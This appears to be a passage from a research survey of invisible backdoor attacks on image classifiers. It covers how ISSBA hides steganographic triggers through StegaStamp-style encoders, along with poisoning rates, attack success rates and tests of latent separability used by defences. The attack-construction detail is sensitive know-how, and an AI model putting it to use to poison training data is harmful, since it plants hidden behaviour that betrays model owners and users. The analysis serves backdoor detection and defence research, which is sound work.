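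In *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks via Steganography and Regularization*, Li, Xue and colleagues (2019) used this method to make a trigger. They hid one fixed message in the poisoned images, gave those images the target label, and retrained an existing network on them. Neural networks were already good at detecting this kind of steganography, so Li and colleagues expected a classifier to pick up a signal people couldn't see.

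Later systems train two neural networks together. An encoder takes an image and a message and produces a nearly identical image, and a decoder recovers the message from the new image alone. ISSBA borrows its design from *StegaStamp* (Tancik, Mildenhall and Ng, 2019), a system meant to hide web links in printed photographs for phone cameras to read.

The encoder turns a 100-bit message into a small colour grid and enlarges the grid to the size of the photograph. It then feeds the grid and the photograph into a U-Net, a network that shrinks an image through several layers and enlarges it again, with direct links between layers of equal size to preserve fine detail. The U-Net outputs a residual, a pattern that the program adds to the photograph. The decoder straightens the image it receives and outputs one number between 0 and 1 for each bit of the message.

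During training, Tancik and colleagues randomly tilted, blurred, recoloured and compressed each encoded image, and added noise, before passing it to the decoder. These changes would destroy a message stored in the last binary digits of the pixel values, so the encoder had to learn a more robust way to embed it. In 1,890 photographs of prints and screens, the decoder read 98.7% of the bits correctly.

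### From hidden string to target class

An ISSBA attacker needs to control only some of the training data. The attacker trains an encoder and decoder on clean images, then picks a string, such as the name or number of the target class. The attacker uses the encoder to hide this string in some of the training images and gives those images the target label. The victim then trains a classifier on the data as usual. To use the backdoor, the attacker uses the encoder to hide the same string in a new image.

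The encoder and decoder learn by reducing a weighted sum of four losses. *Invisible Backdoor Attack With Sample Specific Triggers* gives the weights:

L = 2.0 L_R + 1.5 L_P + 0.5 L_C + 1.5 L_M

- L_R is the squared size of the residual.
- L_P is LPIPS, which estimates how different two images look by comparing their activations in a vision network.
- L_C comes from a critic, a third network that learns to tell encoded images from originals.
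- L_M measures the decoder's errors in reading the message.

The first three terms train the encoder to change the image as little as possible, while the fourth trains it to leave a trace that the decoder can read. The weights alone do not show which term matters most, because the four losses are on different scales. In the original StegaStamp training, the first three weights started at zero and rose only after the decoder had become accurate.

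The victim never receives the decoder or the string, so the classifier must learn to detect the trace without them. This is easier than decoding, because the decoder must recover every bit of any message, while the classifier only has to distinguish images with this one string from images with none. The ISSBA paper describes the result as a mapping from the string to the target label, but nothing in the training forces the classifier to use the string's content. It could instead learn any regular mark that the encoder leaves, such as a slight tint. WaNet's noise mode discourages such shortcuts. The equivalent for ISSBA would be to add training images that carry other strings and keep their true labels, but ISSBA does not do this.

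### What counts as sample-specific

The ISSBA team calls an attack sample-specific if any two different images get different triggers:

T(G(xᵢ)) ≠ T(G(xⱼ)) whenever xᵢ ≠ xⱼ

G is the program that makes the poisoned image, and T(G(x)) is the trigger in that image. Whether an attack meets the definition depends on what counts as the trigger. The team says that Blended fails because it uses the same picture every time, but for ISSBA they take the trigger to be the residual. By that standard Blended passes too, since its change is a fraction a of the difference between the fixed picture and the image x. If the trigger is instead whatever the attacker chooses, ISSBA fails, because every poisoned image contains the same string. *UMD* (2023), a paper on detecting backdoored models, similarly says that sample-specific attacks still apply one common function to every image, and only the resulting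 pixel changes differ.

The definition is also easy to satisfy. Two patterns count as different even if they differ by only one step in one pixel's value, and a trigger made for one image may still work on another. Nguyen and Tran's earlier input-aware attack was stricter in its aim, according to *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition*. They designed its triggers not to be reusable, so that one image's trigger fails on another.

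### Success rates

The ISSBA team tested the attack on 200 ImageNet classes, with 500 training images each, and on photographs of 100 people from MS-Celeb-1M, a face-recognition data set. They poisoned 10% of the training images. Their "Blended" trigger is the same 20 by 20 white square that they used for BadNets, at 10% opacity on images of 224 by 224 pixels, rather than the full-image blend described earlier.

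| Data set | Attack | Clean accuracy | ASR | PSNR (dB) | Largest change (of 255) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | none | 85.8% | 0.0% | – | – |
| ImageNet | BadNets square | 85.9% | 99.7% | 25.6 | 236 |
| ImageNet | Faint square | 85.1% | 95.8% | 45.8 | 23 |
| ImageNet | ISSBA | 85.5% | 99.5% | 27.2 | 83 |
| Faces | none | 97.3% | 0.1% | – | – |
| Faces | BadNets square | 96.0% | 100% | 25.6 | 230 |
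| Faces | Faint square | 95.7% | 99.1% | 45.7 | 23 |
| Faces | ISSBA | 96.5% | 100% | 28.7 | 91 |

At a poisoning rate of 2%, ISSBA's ASR was still above 95% on both data sets. But 2% of the 100,000 ImageNet images is 2,000, four times the number of genuine images in any class. At 10%, about 95% of the images with the target label are poisoned, so a filter that flags the smaller group within a class as suspicious would flag the genuine images.

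ISSBA's ASR is also high on other networks and data sets. With VGG-16, a different network design, the ISSBA team got 98.6% on ImageNet and 100% on faces. Zhong, Qian and Zhang (2022), in *Imperceptible Backdoor Attack*, ran the published code on traffic signs and celebrity faces and got an ASR above 99.8% on both. *FIBA* (2021), which proposes a rival attack for medical images, reports 99.3% for ISSBA on pictures of skin lesions.

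The ISSBA team took about seven and a half hours to train the encoder on ImageNet, but an attacker can reuse a trained encoder on other datasets. An encoder trained on faces gave an ASR of 99.4% on ImageNet, and one trained on ImageNet gave 99.5% on faces. The backdoors also worked at least 99.9% of the time on images of random noise with the string added, which suggests the classifier can detect the trace without a recognisable picture underneath.

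### How invisible is it?

PSNR, or peak signal-to-noise ratio, is a standard measure of how closely an altered image matches the original. The calculation squares the change in every colour value, averages the squares and takes the root, which gives the root-mean-square change, or RMS. Then

PSNR = 20 log₁₀(255 / RMS)

in decibels (dB). A higher figure means a smaller change. Making every change ten times smaller adds 20 dB, and halving every change adds about 6 dB.

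By this formula, ISSBA's 27.2 dB on ImageNet means an RMS change of about 11 steps out of 255. The BadNets square comes to 13 steps and the faint square to 1.3. By PSNR, ISSBA is barely less visible than an opaque white square and far more visible than a faint one. The ISSBA team nevertheless judged that their poisoned images looked natural and that the faint square was still quite obvious, especially on a dark background.

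PSNR is misleading here because it averages error over the whole image. The square covers only 0.8% of the pixels, so the unchanged 99.2% hide most of its effect. Halving the square's side would cut its area to a quarter and raise its PSNR by 6 dB, to about 31.7. It would then score better than ISSBA, even though it would still be a solid white square. The faint square's 45.8 dB is roughly the opaque square's 25.6 dB plus the 20 dB gained by reducing opacity to one-tenth.

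A full-image blend is a fairer comparison. The 20% opacity blend in the earlier worked example changes a typical pixel value by 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, which gives a PSNR of about 23 dB. ISSBA's trigger is therefore about 4 dB fainter than that of the Blended attack most benchmarks use.

Other measures rank the triggers differently. Zhong and colleagues averaged the absolute changes without squaring them, which gives less weight to a few large changes. ISSBA's average was 5.0 steps on traffic signs and 5.8 on faces, at least 25 times the 0.2 for a 6 by 6 patch. *Backdoor Attack with Sparse and Invisible Trigger* (2023) uses four measures, including the number of changed pixels and the largest single change, and finds that only its own attack does well on all four. Counting changed pixels penalises every spread trigger, even an invisible one. ISSBA's largest change is a more serious problem,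 because it reaches 33% of the possible range on ImageNet and the paper's limit is 10%.

Whether people would notice the noise depends on the image and the length of the message. Tancik and colleagues acknowledge that their encoder's residual is often very subtle in detailed textures but sometimes perceptible in large smooth areas, such as a clear sky. Their PSNR fell from 29.9 dB for 50 bits to 28.5 for 100 and 21.8 for 200. ISSBA's trigger can reasonably be called "invisible" on a busy photograph viewed casually, but not on every image.

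### Using another image's trigger

The ISSBA paper also tests whether each trigger works only on its own image. For each test image x, it computes the residual for another test image x' and adds that residual to x. If the backdoor needed a residual made for x, the attack success rate should have dropped to almost zero. It dropped from 99.5% to 23.3% on ImageNet, but only from 100% to 98.1% on faces.

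The face triggers are therefore sample-specific by the paper's definition but almost completely interchangeable in practice. The team suggests that triggers carry over between faces because faces have similar features. Even on ImageNet, the figure of 23.3% is far above zero.

Similar images may not be enough by themselves, and how the encoder makes its pattern seems to matter as well. *M-to-N Backdoor Paradigm* (2022) reports the same test on another attack that generates its triggers with a neural network. The ASR fell quickly with mismatched residuals, even on handwritten digits and traffic signs, which are also fairly uniform.

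In *Towards Sample-specific Backdoor Attack with Clean Labels via Attribute Trigger*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2023) took the residual from a single ISSBA image and used it as a fixed trigger on every poisoned image, in training and at test time. They tested three such residuals on 100 ImageNet classes. All three had a higher ASR than ordinary ISSBA at every poisoning rate, and at 1% the gap was more than 30 percentage points.

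ISSBA's residuals do vary on ImageNet, since using one fixed residual for every image would otherwise have made little difference. The variation makes the backdoor harder to learn, but an attacker accepts this in the hope of evading defences that look for one repeated pattern. The ISSBA paper reports that the attack resisted six defences.

ISSBA's disadvantage is greater when the attacker leaves the labels unchanged. In this setting, Zhu and colleagues added ISSBA noise to 80% of the target class's images, and the ASR was only 0.9%. SIG's fixed stripes can work without label changes, but Zhu and colleagues argue that ISSBA's noise is too weak and too variable to compete with the class's ordinary features.

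### The shared part

One way to think about these results is to split each residual into two parts:

r(x) = c + d(x)

Here c is the average residual over many images, and d(x) is the part specific to image x, which mostly cancels in the average. A direct test would add c alone to new images and measure the ASR. The nearest later work adds an average residual to new images, but for watermarks, which use the same kind of encoder and decoder to mark where an image came from. It therefore measures how many bits the decoder reads correctly, not how often a classifier gives the target label.

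Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested StegaStamp itself in *Training robust watermarking model may hurt authentication!*. They trained it with and without the random distortions, on CelebA faces and on COCO, which contains varied everyday scenes. Then they added residuals from marked images to unmarked ones. Guessing would get 50% of the bits right.

| Images | Distortions in training | Bits read from one residual | Bits read from an average of 30 |
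|---|---|---|---|
| Scenes | no | 67.9% | 66.5% |
| Faces | no | 83.3% | 84.8% |
| Scenes | yes | 95.4% | 99.0% |
| Faces | yes | 100% | 100% |

Averaging loses almost nothing, so the part of the message that carries over must be mostly in c. Like ISSBA's triggers, messages also carry over better between faces than between varied scenes. This is good evidence that StegaStamp encoders add a substantial shared pattern, and that training them to withstand distortion strengthens it.

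It does not fully explain the ISSBA results. If ISSBA kept StegaStamp's distortions, a decoder should be able to read most of the string from a mismatched residual, yet the ImageNet classifier responded to only 23.3% of images with mismatched residuals. The classifier may rely on different traces than the decoder does, since it trained only on residuals that matched their images. It may also have a threshold, as networks trained on blended triggers seem to, so if c supplied half the usual signal, that could be too little for most images. The 23.3% is therefore not an estimate of how much of the pattern is shared.

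The size of the shared part also depends on the encoder's design. In *Residual Transferability in Neural Image Watermarking*, Dong, Li and Wang (2026) averaged the true residuals of 100 images carrying the same message and added the average to 100 other images. They then scored how well the decoder read the message from those images, from 0 (guessing) to 1 (perfect). Three of the five systems they tested scored at least 0.98, while HiDDeN scored 0.28 and RivaGAN 0.08. They did not test StegaStamp.

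HiDDeN combines the message with local image features at every position, and RivaGAN adapts its pattern to the image's content. When Dong and colleagues removed either mechanism, the residuals became much more transferable. Systems with transferable residuals also learned to read messages after seeing fewer images, which suggests that a pattern independent of the image is easier to learn.

Residuals can also differ widely between images without changing how a network responds to them. In *Video Seal*, another watermarking system, the encoder's output depends strongly on the image, but *Transferable Black-Box One-Shot Forging of Watermarks via Image Preference Models* (2025) finds that the decoder tends to ignore the image, which makes the watermark easier to forge. The same could be true of ISSBA's face classifier, whose triggers are interchangeable even though their pixels differ.

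*UMD* applies this idea inside a classifier by replacing a sample-specific trigger with a single fixed change to the activations in an intermediate layer. This worked well for WaNet after only the first of four blocks of layers in a ResNet-18. If this also works for ISSBA, triggers that differ in every pixel could have nearly the same effect a few layers into the network.

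## How far apart do triggered and clean images lie inside the network?

If triggers with different pixels have nearly the same effect inside the network, triggered images may form their own group there, separate from genuine images of the target class. The papers that introduced WaNet and ISSBA both reported that a standard test found no such group. Later measurements found one for each attack, and the early results were weaker evidence than they seemed.

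### The early tests

The standard test comes from Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*. It examines the latent representations of all training images with the same label:

1. Subtract the average representation from each one.
2. Find the direction, v, in which the representations vary most.
3. Measure how far each image lies from the average along v, and square this distance to get an outlier score.
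4. Remove the images with the highest scores and retrain the network.

If the poisoned images lie far from the clean ones, v should point roughly from one group to the other. The smaller group then lies further from the average and gets higher scores. Tran and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with 5,000 clean images and 500 that carried a small mark. Position along v clearly separated the two groups in the latent representations, but not in the raw pixels.

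They also proved a condition under which the method works. Let ε be the poisoned share of the class, and let σ be the largest standard deviation of either group in any direction. A cut-off along v separates nearly all the poisoned images from the clean ones if the groups' averages are at least this far apart:

σ√(6/ε)

A distance of 7.7σ is enough for a class that is 10% poisoned, and about 14σ is enough for one that is 3% poisoned. Smaller distances may also be enough, but rarer poison is harder to find this way.

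Nguyen and Tran repeated the test on 5,000 clean and 1,172 warped CIFAR-10 images. They plotted a histogram of positions along v for each group and called the two "completely inseparable". They suggest this is because a few neurons dominate older backdoors and produce the visible difference, while WaNet does not depend on such neurons.

However, the histograms show only one direction, and natural variety within a class can determine which one. Suppose the representations of clean airplanes have a standard deviation of 4 in one direction and 1 in another. The warped images vary in the same way but are centered 8 units away in the second direction. If they make up 19% of the total, the gap adds 0.19 × 0.81 × 8² ≈ 9.8 to the variance in the second direction, bringing it to 10.8. The variance in the first direction is larger, at 4² = 16, so the test uses the first direction and the histograms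 overlap completely, even though the two groups are eight standard deviations apart in the second.

*Invisible Backdoor Attack With Sample Specific Triggers* reports outlier scores for 50 clean and 50 poisoned images. The clean images had unexpectedly high scores, which the paper presents as a failure of the test. But the scores depend on the relative sizes of the two groups. If the average used for scoring came from these 100 images, it would lie halfway between the groups, and both would get similar scores however far apart they were.

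If the average came from the poisoned ImageNet training set, high scores for clean images would even be a sign of separation. That set had about 20 poisoned images with the target label for every genuine one, so the average would lie about 20 times closer to the centre of the poisoned group than to the centre of the clean group. Because the test squares the distance, clean images would score up to 400 times higher if the gap were wide enough.

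### Measuring the gap directly

A researcher who knows which images are poisoned does not have to guess the right direction. The usual summary is the silhouette score. For each image, a is the average distance to the other images in its own group, and b is the average distance to the images in the other group. The image's score is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

and the overall score is the average over all images. If a = 6 and b = 8, the score is 2/8 = 0.25. If a = 6 and b = 11.4, it is 5.4/11.4 = 0.47. The range is −1 to 1. At zero, an image is on average as far from its own group as from the other one, and below zero it is closer to the other group.

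The two groups may not overlap at all, even with a silhouette score of only 0.25. Small random differences add up across many dimensions, so even images in the same group are far apart. If each group is a round cloud in 64 dimensions, with a standard deviation of σ in each dimension, two images from the same group are typically √(2 × 64) σ ≈ 11.3σ apart. If the centres of the groups are a distance D apart, two images from different groups are typically √(128σ² + D²) apart. A score of 0.25 then means that D is about 10σ, and a score of 0.47 means that it is about 18σ. Real representations are not round clouds, and the gaps would be smaller if most of the variation were in a few dimensions, but a low silhouette score still does not show that many images overlap.

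Many papers instead show a t-SNE plot, which places images in two dimensions so that those with similar representations tend to end up close together. Well-separated round clusters reliably appear as clusters in the plot, but the plot can greatly exaggerate the gap between them. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) shows that adding the same amount to every squared distance leaves the possible plots unchanged. For example, if all distances are 6 within a group and 8 between groups, the silhouette score is 0.25. Adding 1,000 to each squared distance changes the distances to 32.2 and 32.6 and lowers the score to 0.01, but the plot can look exactly the same.

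The order of the distances also stays the same, so two clusters in a plot can still reflect a real difference in which images are closest to each other. A plot without clusters is not conclusive either, because Bergam and colleagues found that adding a single point can destroy the clusters and that t-SNE often places distant outliers among the other points.

A third method uses a support vector machine (SVM), which finds the flat boundary that best divides two labelled groups. A histogram of each image's distance from the boundary shows how much the groups overlap. Because the SVM uses the labels, it is less likely than the spectral test to be misled by natural variety within the class. But it can find a boundary where there is no real difference when there are few images and many dimensions. In 64 dimensions, a flat boundary can perfectly divide almost any 65 points, whatever their labels.

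All these methods rely on knowing which images carry the trigger, either to compute a score or to colour a plot. A defender without that knowledge may not be able to find the separation they measure.

### Six attacks on CIFAR-10

In *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2023) used all three methods. The attacker controlled only the data. The researchers trained ResNet-20, a small network with a 64-number latent representation, on CIFAR-10 with 150 poisoned images (a poisoning rate of 0.3%). They computed silhouette scores for the images labelled as the target class and averaged them over three runs.

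Besides BadNets, Blended and ISSBA, they tested three attacks with local triggers:

- Dynamic is Nguyen and Tran's earlier input-aware attack, which generates a different mark for each image.
- The clean-label attack distorts images that already belong to the target class and adds a patch, without changing their labels.
- TaCT is source-specific. Its patch leads to the target label only on images from one chosen class, and 150 additional patched images from other classes keep their true labels.

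The last column of the table gives b divided by a, which is roughly 1/(1 − s).

| Attack | Trigger | ASR | Silhouette score | Approximate b/a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | local | 99.9% | 0.47 | 1.9 |
| Dynamic | local | 97.5% | 0.44 | 1.8 |
| Clean-label | local | 93.6% | 0.40 | 1.7 |
| ISSBA | spread | 95.3% | 0.39 | 1.6 |
| TaCT | local | 96.5% | 0.29 | 1.4 |
| Blended | spread | 89.0% | 0.26 | 1.4 |

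The plain blend separates triggered from clean images the least of the six attacks, and Qi and colleagues remark that it separates them less than many attacks reputed to be more advanced and stealthy. But the scores for local and spread triggers overlap. ISSBA's spread trigger scores well above TaCT's local one and only 0.003 below the clean-label attack. TaCT's trigger is an opaque square, so its low score probably comes more from its labelling scheme than from the trigger's size. Without TaCT, both spread triggers would score below all the local ones, but two attacks are too few to establish a rule, especially when ISSBA's margin is so small.

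Blended also has the lowest ASR, so the network may not have learned this backdoor as thoroughly as the others. That could explain part of its low score.

The t-SNE plots show poisoned images visibly separated from clean ones for all six attacks, even Blended, and one filter in the same paper removed 96% of the blended images. ISSBA's score of 0.39 suggests that sample-specific triggers do not prevent separation either, although the original ISSBA test used different data sets and much more poison.

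About 97% of the images in the target class are clean, so the score mostly compares the distance from clean images to poisoned ones with the distances among clean images. It contains little information about how tightly the poisoned images cluster.

### Measurements of WaNet

Qi and colleagues tested a version of WaNet in which the attacker supplies only data, but they did not include WaNet in the table. This version needed a poisoning rate of 2%, or 1,000 images, to reach a useful ASR. Its t-SNE plot shows a clear separation between triggered and clean images, but they give no silhouette score.

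*Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through Information Bottleneck* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) includes t-SNE plots from several stages of training on CIFAR-10 with a 10% poisoning rate. Blended images quickly formed a compact cluster away from the target class. Warped images stayed mixed with clean ones early in training and later formed a looser cluster. t-SNE plots don't reliably show how compact a cluster is, but the difference in timing is informative because the network design and plotting method were the same. The result of a separation test can therefore depend on when training stops.

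Clean-label images gradually merged with the target class in Liu and colleagues' plots, but stayed partly separate in Qi and colleagues' experiment, with a silhouette score of 0.40. Liu and colleagues poisoned a quarter of the target class and added random noise to the activations during training, and either difference may have contributed to the different result.

In *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026) report silhouette scores for BadNets, Blended and WaNet, but not ISSBA. Their WaNet attacker controls training, as in the original attack. They used ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the similar CIFAR-100 (100 classes), Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes) and Imagenette (ten ImageNet classes).

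| Data set | Poisoning rate | BadNets | Blended | WaNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 0.507 | 0.473 | 0.382 |
| CIFAR-100 | 5% | 0.511 | 0.435 | 0.492 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 5% | 0.295 | 0.339 | 0.342 |
| Imagenette | 5% | 0.588 | 0.022 | 0.557 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.3% | 0.355 | 0.276 | 0.378 (at 2%) |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.3% | 0.462 | 0.379 | 0.217 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.3% | 0.463 | 0.423 | 0.303 |
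| Imagenette | 0.3% | 0.260 | 0.097 | 0.192 |

WaNet's scores are all well above zero, and most are not far from those of the BadNets patch. Blended scores below BadNets in seven of the eight rows, which agrees with the order that Qi and colleagues found. WaNet also scores below BadNets in six of the seven rows with equal poisoning rates. Neither WaNet nor Blended scores consistently higher than the other. WaNet scores lower on CIFAR-10 at 5% poisoning, but far higher on Imagenette.

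These numbers are not comparable with Qi and colleagues' scores, because Tajalli and colleagues reduced the representations to two dimensions with t-SNE and measured distances on the resulting plot. Their scores are therefore subject to the weaknesses of t-SNE, including its tendency to exaggerate gaps.

The near-zero score for Blended on Imagenette illustrates the problem. The attack had an ASR of 98.9%, so the network had clearly learned the trigger. Tajalli and colleagues also compared the distributions of clean and triggered representations without t-SNE, along directions that help to tell the classes apart. On that measure, Blended scored 1.60, not far below 1.78 for BadNets and 1.73 for WaNet. The blended images may therefore have mixed with clean ones mainly in the two-dimensional t-SNE plot.

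WaNet's poisoned images also split into subgroups by original class. This increases the average distance between them and lowers the silhouette score, even if they are no closer to the clean images. Suppose there are nine equal subgroups, with distances of 2 within a subgroup, 10 between subgroups and 12 to the clean images. A poisoned image then has a = (2 + 8 × 10)/9 ≈ 9.1 and b = 12, for a score of 0.24. If all the poisoned images formed one tight group at the same distance from the clean images, a would be 2 and the score would be 0.83.

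Tajalli and colleagues therefore added an index that compares each subgroup separately with the clean target class. The index is the sum of the two groups' average radii divided by the distance between their centres, so a higher value means more overlap. On CIFAR-10 at 5%, it is 0.57 for BadNets, 0.64 for WaNet and 0.74 for Blended. By this measure, WaNet separates more than Blended, the reverse of the silhouette result. The same is true on the other three data sets at that rate, though the difference on Tiny-ImageNet is very small.

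This index also uses the t-SNE plots. When Tajalli and colleagues recomputed it from the original representations, the new ranking of attacks on CIFAR-10 had a correlation of only 0.52 with the old one. The order of WaNet and Blended is therefore still uncertain.

WaNet's separation on CIFAR-10 is better established. Tajalli and colleagues retrained WaNet and three other attacks with several random seeds and target classes, and all 28 models had silhouette scores of at least 0.37. WaNet's ASR varied from 63.6% to 99.8% between seeds, and the runs with a weaker backdoor left smaller traces in the network. On a vision transformer, WaNet's silhouette score was only 0.195, but its ASR was 22%, so the low score mostly reflects the network's failure to learn the backdoor.

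## Why does spreading a trigger weaken separation in some models and not in others?

The attacker's choice of labels and how thoroughly the network learns the trigger probably affect how far triggered images separate from clean ones more than the area the trigger covers does. Area seems to explain little of the variation. A backdoor that a network has barely learned leaves little trace in its latent representations, but separation also varies among well-learned backdoors.

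### A dominant signal or a separate shortcut

Qi and colleagues describe two explanations of latent separation. In the first, which they trace to Tran, Li and Mądry, the network learns a trigger signal strong enough to outweigh everything else in the picture. The final layer computes each class score as a weighted sum of the latent representation. Suppose a picture of a frog normally scores 10 points higher for "frog" than for "airplane", the target class. The trigger must shift the representation far enough to close that gap. Clean airplane images lack this shift, so the triggered images end up apart from them.

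The second explanation is that the network learns a shortcut, a rule that predicts the target label from the trigger alone. Recognising ordinary pictures and responding to the trigger are then almost unrelated tasks, and nothing in training pushes the network to represent a triggered frog like an airplane. This view is still common. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) attributes latent separation to shortcut learning.

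Qi and colleagues call the two explanations complementary, and both could partly apply to the same network. If the trigger is a dominant signal that merely outweighs the features of the original class, those features should still be present in the latent representation, and triggered images should form subgroups by original class. If the trigger is a pure shortcut and the network ignores those features, all the triggered images should form one group. In Tajalli and colleagues' plots, WaNet's triggered images did split by original class, which fits a dominant signal better than a pure shortcut.

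Neither explanation directly involves the trigger's area. If separation depends on the dominant signal, a patch and a 20% blend should both separate clearly, because both are strong signals and their total pixel changes are similar. WaNet's warp and ISSBA's noise are fainter than the blend, but a network can amplify a faint signal, so these two triggers should separate less only if the network responds to them more weakly.

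If the shortcut is what matters, separation should depend on whether the network can recognise the trigger without analysing the rest of the picture. This is easy for a fixed patch or a fixed blended picture. It is harder for ISSBA, whose noise varies between images, although the noise seems to include a shared pattern the network could use. It should be hardest for WaNet, because the warp shows only at edges and in texture, and noise mode makes some of the simplest cues unreliable.

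The measurements don't follow this order. Blended had a lower silhouette score than ISSBA in Qi and colleagues' tests, and neither Blended nor WaNet consistently separates more than the other. Separation is also not a necessary property of backdoors, since Qi and colleagues showed that an attacker who only supplies data can deliberately suppress it and keep a high ASR.

### A few neurons or many

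Nguyen and Tran suggested that a few neurons dominate in older backdoors but none do in WaNet. This could matter to a detector that inspects neurons one at a time, but it would not by itself bring triggered and clean images closer together. If a trigger raises one neuron's activation by 8, the latent representation moves 8 units. If it raises 64 neurons by 1 each, the representation also moves √64 = 8 units. The silhouette score and the spectral test depend on distances and variances, so they treat the two cases alike. WaNet would separate less only if its total shift were also smaller.

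Some evidence also suggests that WaNet depends on particular neurons about as much as BadNets does. In *Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues applied Adversarial Neuron Pruning, which removes neurons that are unusually sensitive to small perturbations. On CIFAR-10, it cut WaNet's ASR from 99.2% to 1.7% and lowered clean accuracy from 92.1% to 89.5%. For BadNets, ASR fell from 100% to 3.8% and clean accuracy from 93.5% to 87.6%. WaNet was therefore no harder to remove by pruning, although these results do not show how many neurons carried each backdoor.

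### Labels and layers

An all-to-all scheme labels a triggered frog "horse", so the model cannot predict the label from the trigger alone and must also use the true class. If the labelling matters more than the trigger's area, even a small patch should behave differently under this scheme.

Hou, Luo and colleagues (*FLARE*, 2024) tested this on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18. They trained BadNets and WaNet backdoors with all-to-one, all-to-all and untargeted labels (where each poisoned image gets a random class). ASR rose rapidly towards 100% during the first ten epochs in the all-to-one attacks, but stayed below clean accuracy in the all-to-all attacks.

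Hou and colleagues conclude that all-to-all backdoors are not easier to learn than ordinary features. But the slower rise does not show that the network is slow to detect the trigger. Some of the delay is unavoidable, because a network that cannot yet recognise a frog cannot reliably label a triggered one "horse".

Their saliency maps, which mark the parts of a picture that most affect the network's prediction, are more informative. For all-to-one BadNets, the marked area was small and centred on the patch. With the same patch but all-to-all or untargeted labels, the marked area covered ordinary parts of the picture and was larger than for clean images. All-to-all WaNet gave a similar result. The network therefore relied on the patch alone only when the patch was enough to determine the label.

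Hou and colleagues used t-SNE to plot 2,000 random training images at several depths in the network, with a poisoning rate of 10%. All-to-all BadNets images were clearly separate from clean ones in early and middle layers, such as layers 6 and 10, but less so in deep ones. Untargeted BadNets images were also separate in the early and middle layers. All-to-all WaNet images were hardly separate in most layers.

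A plausible explanation for all-to-all BadNets is that the middle layers represent the patch and the frog in a patched frog image separately, and the later layers combine them into evidence for "horse". The network then no longer needs a distinct trigger signal. An all-to-one network can carry the signal unchanged to the final layer, because the signal alone determines the label. A detector that uses only the last hidden layer could therefore miss an all-to-all patch that was obvious a few layers earlier.

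WaNet may lack the early separation because its trigger slightly shifts whatever edges the picture contains, while a patch is a distinctive shape that an early filter can match. But the plots are weak evidence that no separation exists. They include all ten classes, so each target class has only about 20 triggered and 180 clean images. In deep layers, the large differences between classes could hide a small but consistent gap within each class. *UMD* also successfully replaced the warp with one fixed change to early activations, which suggests that the warp has a common effect there.

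### Overlap with the main task

If separation comes from learning two unrelated tasks, a backdoor that shares more with ordinary classification should separate less. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Impacts of Task Similarity on Backdoor Attack and Detection*, define this overlap in terms of probabilities. They treat a task as a distribution over pairs of an image and a label, and define the distance between two tasks, D and D', as

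d(D, D') = max over h of [average of h under D − average of h under D']

Here h can be any function that gives each pair a number from 0 to 1, like the score of an ideal detector. If the two tasks are identical, no detector can get a difference above 0. If they have no pairs in common, a detector can give 1 to every pair from D and 0 to every pair from D', so the distance is 1.

Tang and colleagues measured the distance between the ordinary task and the backdoor task on CIFAR-10, using backdoors that lead from one class to another. They scaled the distance to remove most of the effect of the poisoning rate. At their highest poisoning rate, the scaled distance was 0.98 for BadNets' patch, 0.99 for SIG's full-image stripes and 1.00 for the input-aware attack, which gives each image its own mark. The stripes were no closer to the ordinary task than the patch was, even though they cover the whole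 image.

One reason is that even a small artificial change makes an image unlikely to occur as a natural photograph. Tang and colleagues estimate that BadNets and SIG images are both about 400 times less likely to occur naturally than the originals. However, their comparison leaves out Blended, WaNet and ISSBA, and the distance mainly describes how distinguishable the two tasks are in principle, not where a particular network places triggered images.

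Zhang and colleagues examine the network itself, using two measures. The first, orthogonality, is the angle between two gradients. A gradient is the direction in which a small change to the weights would raise the loss fastest. They compute one average gradient for a batch of 1,024 clean images and another for a batch of triggered ones. At 90 degrees, a small training step on clean images barely changes the backdoor loss. As the angle shrinks, the effect grows with its cosine. Zhang and colleagues treat about 70 degrees as effectively orthogonal in a deep network.

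Their second measure, linearity, tests whether the backdoor follows a simple rule. They select the 3% of neurons that contribute most on triggered images, add random noise to the inputs of this sub-network, and fit a linear relationship between the changes in its inputs and outputs. The score is R², which is 1 for a perfect fit. The results below are for fully trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10.

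| Attack | Trigger | Linearity | Gradient angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | local | 0.99 | 78.8° |
| Blended | spread | 1.00 | 72.6° |
| SIG | spread | 0.77 | 72.2° |
| WaNet | spread | 0.82 | 65.4° |
| ISSBA | spread | 1.00 | 70.0° |

For comparison, a network without a backdoor has a linearity of 0.47. Zhang and colleagues argue that higher linearity goes with clearer latent separation. This could help explain weak separation for WaNet, but not for Blended, which has a linearity of 1.00 and a low silhouette score. Some spread triggers have high linearity and others have low linearity, so spread alone does not determine linearity.

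WaNet has the smallest angle in the table. Its cosine is 0.42, compared with 0.19 for BadNets, so ordinary training should interfere with the warp about twice as much as with the BadNets patch, other things being equal. All four spread triggers have smaller angles than the patch, which is the best evidence in these results that spreading a trigger increases its overlap with the main task.

However, the angles are not very stable. When Zhang and colleagues used the warp without WaNet's special training, two experiments with the same stated settings gave angles of 60 and 74 degrees. That difference is as large as the gap between WaNet and BadNets. Linearity was steadier. Without the special training, it was 0.93 to 0.95 at three poisoning rates, compared with 0.82 for the full attack. Most of WaNet's low linearity therefore seems to come from how the attacker trains the network rather than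 from the warp.

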